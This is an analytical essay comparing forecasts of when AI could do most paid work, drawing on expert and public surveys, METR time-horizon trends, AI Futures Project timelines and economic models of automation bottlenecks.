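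Together, these give a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, compared with about a 20% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a mean, which confident individuals can pull upwards, and the second comes from medians. But some experts may well think that AI could transform society without being better than nine out of ten professionals in every office job. If they are right, AGI is too strict a milestone for judging when AI might do most work.

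The panel's opinion is changing, but more slowly than the researchers' opinion changed in 2023. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the impact question in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in membership cannot explain the rise. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

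### Anthropic's staff and the public

People who build AI expect it to be able to do most of their work much sooner than other workers do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. More than half of the employees thought AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers who expected this of their own jobs.

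On average, employees thought AI could do 75% of their working hours by 2030, while US workers thought it could do 28% of theirs, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

Both averages could be correct, because they describe different jobs. Much of the work at an AI company is programming, research and writing, which AI already does relatively well, while many US workers drive, cook, lift or look after people. The employees' 75% is therefore not a forecast for the whole economy. The public's figure still looks low. The MIT results suggest that the best models of 2025 could already do about 44% of US work tasks, although a share of tasks is not the same as a share of hours.

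Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of employees and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This comparison is cleaner because everyone was judging the same event. The groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, so they differ mainly about how fast it will improve.

Sacher and colleagues then entered each person's answers into an economic model that Anthropic had published in September. The model uses a person's views on AI's capability and adoption, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the scenarios that came with the model. In the first, AI matters about as much as the internet, and in another, it can do half of all knowledge work by 2030.

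The median US adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, while the median employee's answers implied 17.1%. An economy doubles in about 13 years at the first rate and in four and a half at the second. Even the public's figure is around twice the normal growth rate of recent decades. These rates come from the model rather than from predictions by either group, and a different model could turn the same answers into much lower growth.

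Beliefs about time savings explain more of the difference than any other factor. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Beliefs about how much work AI can do compound the difference. AI that can do 28% of someone's work in half the time saves 14% of their week, while AI that can do 75% in a quarter of the time saves 56%.

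In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This agreement is almost the reverse of what Karger and colleagues found among experts, who disagreed more about AI's economic effects than about the technology.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Anthropic's employees have better information about AI than most people because they use the newest models all day and may see unreleased systems. But people who expect AI to stall are less likely to work there, and the company is worth more if AI succeeds. Colleagues who talk every day can also come to share the same mistakes. The survey was an internal poll, and Park notes its repeated warnings that the answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts.

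Using the product seems to raise expectations outside the company too. Anthropic surveyed Claude users for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), and over 35% of them predicted that AI would be able to do most of their work within a year. These users use AI enough to know what it can do, but they probably also started using it because their work suited it.

The public sample also has gaps. The polling company Morning Consult recruited it from a voluntary online panel, so it excludes adults who do not use the internet. The company weighted the answers by age, sex, race, education, region and income, but this cannot correct for any unusual interest in technology among panel members. Between 12% and 21% of respondents chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excludes those answers. Still, the results seem stable. When Morning Consult surveyed 7,613 adults in September,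 the implied growth rate was 5.6%, though the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%.

People outside the industry can have motives too. A worker may not want to believe that a machine could do the job they depend on for income. An academic who has spent twenty years on a problem may overestimate how hard it is. AI researchers, by contrast, gain funding and status if people think their field is about to change the world, which would push them to forecast earlier dates.

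Past accuracy helps only a little in choosing between these groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that LEAP's experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

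### Which dates fall in the 2030s

Another survey shows how strongly selection can affect the result. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its early dates, invites anyone interested to predict the coming year's AI progress. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the 2025 survey had a median date of 2030 for HLMI. The project defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Unlike AI Impacts' definition, this leaves out physical work and cost.

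| Milestone | Respondents | Survey date | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled by Adamczewski | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2073 |
| AI better than humans at every cognitive task | AI Futures Project's participants | 2025 | 2030 |
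| Most of the LEAP panel agrees that AGI exists | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Most of the LEAP panel agrees that AGI exists | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| AI able to do at least 80% of the respondent's own work | Anthropic staff | August 2026 | 2030 or earlier |

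Only the AI Futures Project row and the last two rows have medians as early as the 2030s. One of these three covers only software work, and the other two record the views of people who work at an AI company or volunteered for a forecasting survey about AI.

The remaining rows are still relevant to the 2030s, because a median date of 2047 leaves a substantial chance of earlier arrival. The original HLMI forecast rises from 20% by 2031 to 50% by 2047, which implies a chance between a third and two-fifths by 2040. LEAP's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The FAOL and pooled forecasts are both below 20% by 2040.

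These milestones are also all harder to reach than "most economically valuable work". HLMI covers every task, FAOL covers every occupation, and LEAP's AGI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job. An AI that could do 60% of the economy's work by value would meet none of these definitions. Experts who give HLMI a one-in-three chance by 2040 should therefore give "most work" a higher chance by that date, but these surveys did not measure how much higher.

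## Forecasts based on trends and on AI speeding up AI research

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They take a measure of AI capability that has grown steadily, choose the level they think a milestone requires, and calculate when the measure will reach that level if the trend continues. Several of these calculations give dates in 2027, decades before most of the survey medians. The earliest dates also assume that AI will speed up the research that improves AI.

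### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the measure behind many of these calculations. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then has each AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

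chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An AI with that horizon succeeds at about half of such tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original set of tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

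| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The newsletter Understanding AI lists most of these values. Those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. With that set, the horizon's doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

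By May 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's test could measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

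### From a trend to a date

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To estimate when AI will be able to do a month-long task, a forecaster first works out how many times the horizon has to double:

number of doublings = log2(167 / current horizon)

A 13.9-fold increase from 12 hours takes log2(13.9), or 3.8, doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that would take 338 days from February 2026, ending in January 2027. At 196 days per doubling, it would take 745 days, ending in February 2028.

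| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 89 days | Date if doubling takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | 3.8 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 5.3 hours, the low end of the estimate | 5.0 | April 2027 | October 2028 |
| 66 hours, the high end of the estimate | 1.3 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, April 2026 | 5.8 | September 2027 | May 2029 |

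The second and third rows use the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) gives in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model, and had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The other 26 times were estimates.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move the first date in the table by about three and a half months. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too,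 but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. This may make past growth look more impressive than it was, because models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and o1. But growth was even faster after o1. Time horizons rose from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 102 days, compared with about one every 190 days between GPT-4 and o1.

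### Why software may not be typical

Even a reliable forecast of when AI could do month-long software tasks would not establish when it could do most work. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people METR times on these tasks are like new hires who know nothing about the project, so an experienced employee could do much more in the same eight hours. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. When METR's researchers judged AI's work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, its measured performance was substantially lower.

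The way developers train AI helps explain this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research project to start, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

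METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software and grows at the same rate, the field is 6.6 doublings behind, which is 1.6 years at 89 days per doubling or 3.6 years at 196 days. That delay would still allow AI to do most office work in the early 2030s. Slower growth would matter more than a lower starting level, and growth could well be slower in fields where computers can't check the answers.

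### How AI could speed up AI research

The calculations so far assume a constant growth rate. The feedback argument gives a reason to expect the rate to rise:

1. AI does part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and analysing experiments.
2. Researchers therefore find improvements sooner.
3. The improvements lead to more capable AI.
4. The more capable AI does more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

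The cycle can speed up or slow down, depending on whether research effort grows faster than the work needed for the next improvement. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the research effort, and the first generation takes 12 months to develop. If each new generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. If each needs three times as much work, they take 18 and 27 months. AI does a growing share of the research in both cases, so forecasters cannot tell from that growth alone whether the cycle is speeding up or slowing down.

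Limited computing power, slow experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas all weaken the cycle in which AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by asking how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the overall rate of progress.

AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from training models with more computing power, which depends on the supply of chips. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

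Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally, using a standard economic formula (the Cobb-Douglas function):

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, researchers use up the easier ideas first. Working faster brings them to the harder ones sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to perhaps ten times the labour, as if each researcher had ten days' working time every day. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times.

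Computing power could become a tighter limit later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it plausible that a shortage would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large models, in which case researchers could not discover them with small experiments. A discovery does not improve an AI system until somebody trains a model that uses it, which takes time.

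### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project combines trends and feedback in its AI Futures Model, which estimates dates for several milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
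- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

TED-AI is the most relevant milestone for paid work. The project describes it as AI that could automate all white-collar work. This is a stricter standard than "most work" for office jobs, but it does not require the AI to do any physical work.

The model originally used METR's time horizon to date the Automated Coder, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, lowered his estimate of the required horizon (at 80% success) from three years of work to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

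Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

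The forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift. An earlier METR study measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x moves the date to May 2029. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after correcting for one unusually strong model, starting from 2x gives November 2027.

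| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| First-quarter update | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The uncertainty around these medians is large. In August, Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070. The forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible.

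In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all predicted that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. For comparison, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

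### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The authors' biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

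Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution at 1.7x, because 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a contribution that large by November was less than 4%. When they kept only the model's simulations that matched it, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

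This inference works only if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, AI is the main cause, and the effect will keep growing.

The evidence for faster progress is fairly good. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured this acceleration on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. But at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2x, which would be much easier to reconcile with the August forecasts. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

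The cause is harder to establish. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. If AI had begun to speed up AI research, one might expect progress at the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, but each company sped up only once.

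Other one-off causes are possible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested earlier in the year that Anthropic might have been catching up with rivals or using unusually large amounts of computing power for training. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its argument that AI has since become the main cause is redacted.

Evidence from staff surveys is weak. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey Anthropic had used to assess risk, citing its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. An experiment gives better evidence that newer models speed up research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with only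 one task, making a training script run faster, where success is easy to measure.

The most uncertain part is whether AI's effect on the pace of AI research will keep growing. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's progress has been roughly steady since it sped up. That could mean the effect isn't growing, but it is also consistent with a growing effect, since by Cotra's reasoning AI's contribution has to grow just to keep the pace steady.

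In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes chose the wrong measures of success in open-ended research. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) judged that the model probably could not fully automate AI research. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore appear in 2027 only if, in little more than a year, AI acquired the judgement it still lacks.

Davidson seems about right that the evidence strongly supports earlier dates for automated AI research but only moderately supports the idea that progress would then keep accelerating. The 2027 dates deserve to be taken seriously, but nearly all the evidence behind them comes from one company. The authors' agreement adds little further support because they all changed their minds mainly in response to the same report.

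### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, a second company, OpenAI, published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

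AI-assisted research could have caused this, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. The timing fits, but the size of the change is harder to explain, since six months at the new rate reduces loss by as much as three and a half years at the old rate. However, the old rate would have been low if OpenAI had not been scaling up, so the comparison does not rule out gw's explanation.

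Lower loss also does not necessarily mean better work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use the extra text they generate while working on a problem. Unless this or something similar explains the difference, the loss data are better evidence of a change in OpenAI's pretraining than of a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.

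### The case for later dates

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts start from the wrong measurements. He compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At 80% success, extrapolations of METR's measurements give a horizon 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 110 times as long as those in either company's data.

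If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would delay a milestone by only 1.2 years at 89 days per doubling and 2.7 years at 196 days. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing, because the horizon in OpenAI's real work rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If horizons in tests double every 89 days and horizons in real work double half as often, the gap grows about fourfold every year, and dates based on tests become less and less relevant to actual jobs.

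Four months of data from one company are weak evidence of a trend. The results also depend on which tasks employees give to AI, and they may give it harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But Naam's argument is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and with Epoch AI's experience. Hong found that the two models that lead the ECI were among those that failed to meet Epoch's standard for its employees.

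This objection is more serious for most paid work than for AI research. AI companies can choose research problems that computers can check, and they have strong reasons to reorganise their work around AI. An insurer or a hospital has less freedom to do so. AI research could therefore speed up dramatically in 2027 while AI still makes too many mistakes in other jobs.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

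In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what had happened. Most had underestimated AI's progress, some by a wide margin.

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
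| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was also among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after its start would take 27 to 34 months.

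Todd attributes many of the errors to which trend forecasters chose to extrapolate. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. Forecasters who assumed a rate between the old and new ones were too cautious. Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026, when she predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks.

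This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume an imminent slowdown. It is weaker support for predicted dates in the 2030s, because most of the forecasts covered less than two years and many were about benchmarks, where AI tends to improve fastest, rather than actual jobs.

Forecasts of economic effects have done better. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds there has been none. AI use grew somewhat faster than most had predicted. At the end of 2025, AI assisted in 5.7% of work tasks, compared with the expected 4%. But people underestimated AI's capabilities by much more than they underestimated its use at work.

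## Why capable AI may not mean automated work

The best AI models of 2025 could do about 44% of US work tasks, but firms use AI for far fewer. Part of this gap is delay, since many firms have only begun to try the tools. The rest comes from obstacles that can keep people in a job even after AI can do it.

### Costs, rules and preferences

A firm that automates a task pays for more than the AI, so the same AI can be worth installing at one firm but not at another. Suppose an insurer would save $20 on every claim that an AI agent settles, but connecting the agent to its old databases costs $500,000. An insurer with 250,000 claims a year would recover that cost in about five weeks. One with 5,000 claims a year would need five years, by which time the system may be out of date.

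Firms have to keep spending time checking AI's work, as the review times for GDPval showed. A firm can check just a sample if it can tolerate the errors that get through. If one payment in 1,000 is misdirected and costs $200 to correct, the average loss is 20 cents per payment. The same error rate would be unacceptable for building designs, because no saving on drafting can make up for an unsafe building.

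Companies can usually install a new technology faster than they can reorganise work around it. When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work. AI may follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. An insurer can give its clerks a chatbot in a week. If it wants AI agents to settle claims and clerks to handle only disputes, it has to rewrite job descriptions, retrain people and decide who is responsible for wrongly refused claims.

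The law can also require a person to do or approve the work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) lists rules that protect licensed professionals among the barriers to full automation, along with the need for human checks in medicine, law and finance. If a licensed engineer has to sign every structural design and can responsibly check ten a week, output is limited to ten designs a week per engineer, even if AI drafts each one in minutes. Liability can also favour human professionals where no licence is required. When an outside professional makes a mistake, the firm that hired them can often recover some of its losses from their insurer. If the firm might have to bear the whole cost of an AI's mistake, it may prefer the professional even when the AI makes fewer mistakes.

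Finally, some customers want to deal with a person, and making AI more capable does not remove that preference. Tawil expects therapists and judges, among others, to be safe from automation for the immediate future. But a large enough price difference can weaken the preference. Someone who would pay $10 extra to talk to a human adviser may not pay $500 extra.

Some of these obstacles will last longer than others. Connecting software and checking work are tasks that better AI should make cheaper, whereas licensing rules depend on legislators and preferences depend on customers. Competition could also reduce the delay, because a new insurer built around AI has no old databases to connect or departments to reorganise. Tawil reports that people alarmed about AI's effect on jobs expect such firms to speed up layoffs at older ones. That effect is more plausible in software or marketing than in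 healthcare, where a new hospital needs the same licences as existing ones.

### Tasks that hold up all the others

Even if a firm overcame these obstacles for most of its work, the remaining work could limit its gains. Suppose AI does a share a of the hours of work behind a product instantly and at no cost, and the rest takes as long as before. Each unit then needs only 1 − a of the original hours, so the same staff can produce at most 1/(1 − a) times as much. That limit is 2 times the original output if AI takes over 50% of the work, 5 times at 80%, and 100 times at 99%.

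Faster AI does little to raise output once the work left to people takes up most of the time. When AI does 80% of the work, a system four times as fast as people raises output 2.5-fold, and one a hundred times as fast raises it 4.8-fold. Extending AI from 80% of the work to 90% doubles the maximum gain in output, from fivefold to tenfold.

The formula assumes that the people whose work AI takes over can do the remaining work. Claims clerks, for example, may not be able to inspect flooded houses. If they can't, an insurer with twenty inspectors settles no more claims than before and needs fewer clerks. AI can therefore eliminate jobs without raising output.

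It also assumes fixed proportions, so that every claim needs an inspection. In practice the insurer might skip some inspections and rely on photographs. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and higher when firms and customers can more easily replace one kind of work with another. If the cost of the automated tasks falls to a fraction c of what it was, and workers can move to the remaining tasks, output for the same total cost rises by a factor of

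1 / [a × c^(1−σ) + (1 − a)]^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is exactly 1, the factor is 1/c^a. The table shows the results if AI makes its tasks a hundred times cheaper.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI does 50% of the work | AI does 80% of the work | Maximum at 80%, however cheap AI becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.0 times the output | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 12.8 times | 25 times |
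| 1 | 10 times | 40 times | None |
| 2 | 50 times | 80 times | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, there is always a limit to how much automating only some of them can raise output. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call this the case of weak links. In their growth model, automation speeds up growth only gradually, because output still depends on tasks that people do and get better at slowly.

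Weak links also change which work is valuable. In the second row, the tasks that AI takes over fall from 80% of all costs to 29% because they become so cheap, while the human tasks rise from 20% to 71%. AI could therefore do most of the work that is economically valuable today while most spending went to work that people still did. Nobody knows the right elasticity for AI. It probably differs between industries, and it should rise over time as firms redesign their products to need less of whatever is scarce.

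Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's model of O-ring automation concerns the quality of work instead of its quantity. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The model describes work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole result. But when AI takes over some tasks, workers can use the freed time to do their remaining tasks better.

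For example, a consultant's report might need research, analysis and writing. A consultant who does all three reaches a quality of 0.8 on each, so the report's quality is 0.8^3, or 0.51. With only two tasks, the consultant reaches 0.9 on each, and with only one, 0.95.

| Tasks AI does | Report's quality if AI scores 0.7 per task | Report's quality if AI scores 0.9 per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
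| One | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Two | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| All three | 0.34 | 0.73 |

At 0.7, AI is worse than the consultant at every task, yet giving it one task improves the report and makes the consultant more valuable. Giving it a second task makes the report worse than it was without AI. At 0.9, the firm would keep the consultant only if improving the report from 0.73 to 0.77 were worth a salary. AI could therefore improve steadily for years without eliminating a job, then eliminate it all at once. Counting the tasks AI can do would not predict this.

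Software companies provide the best evidence of a bottleneck in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, and compared early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code. But the firms did not complete significantly more pieces of work, and the data rule out a rise above 12%. Reviews of new code took longer, and reviewers sent more of it back.

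Much of this could be because writing code is only part of the work of producing software. If it is a third of the work, 30% faster coding raises output by only about 8%, even if reviewing gets no harder. Reviews took longer, which suggests that reviewing did get harder. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, so they mostly cover weaker agents than those now in use. AI that could review code reliably would remove the review bottleneck.

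### When it pays to automate part of a task

The calculations so far treat each task as either automated or not. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, treats the degree of automation as a choice. Making an AI system more accurate takes more data, more training or a larger model, and each of these brings smaller and smaller gains, so good accuracy can be cheap while near-perfect accuracy is very expensive. A firm keeps paying for accuracy only until the next improvement costs more than the wages it saves, and people do the remaining work.

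The cheapest choice depends heavily on how many firms share the cost. In this invented example, a firm pays $100,000 a year in wages for a task.

| AI system | Yearly cost | Wages saved per firm | Net saving if one firm pays | Net saving each if 10 firms share the cost | Net saving each if 100 firms share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $10,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $59,000 | $59,900 |
| Very good | $40,000 | $85,000 | $45,000 | $81,000 | $84,600 |
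| Near-perfect | $200,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 | $80,000 | $98,000 |

A single firm does best with the good system and keeps people for 40% of the work. Ten firms together would choose the very good system, and a hundred would automate the task completely.

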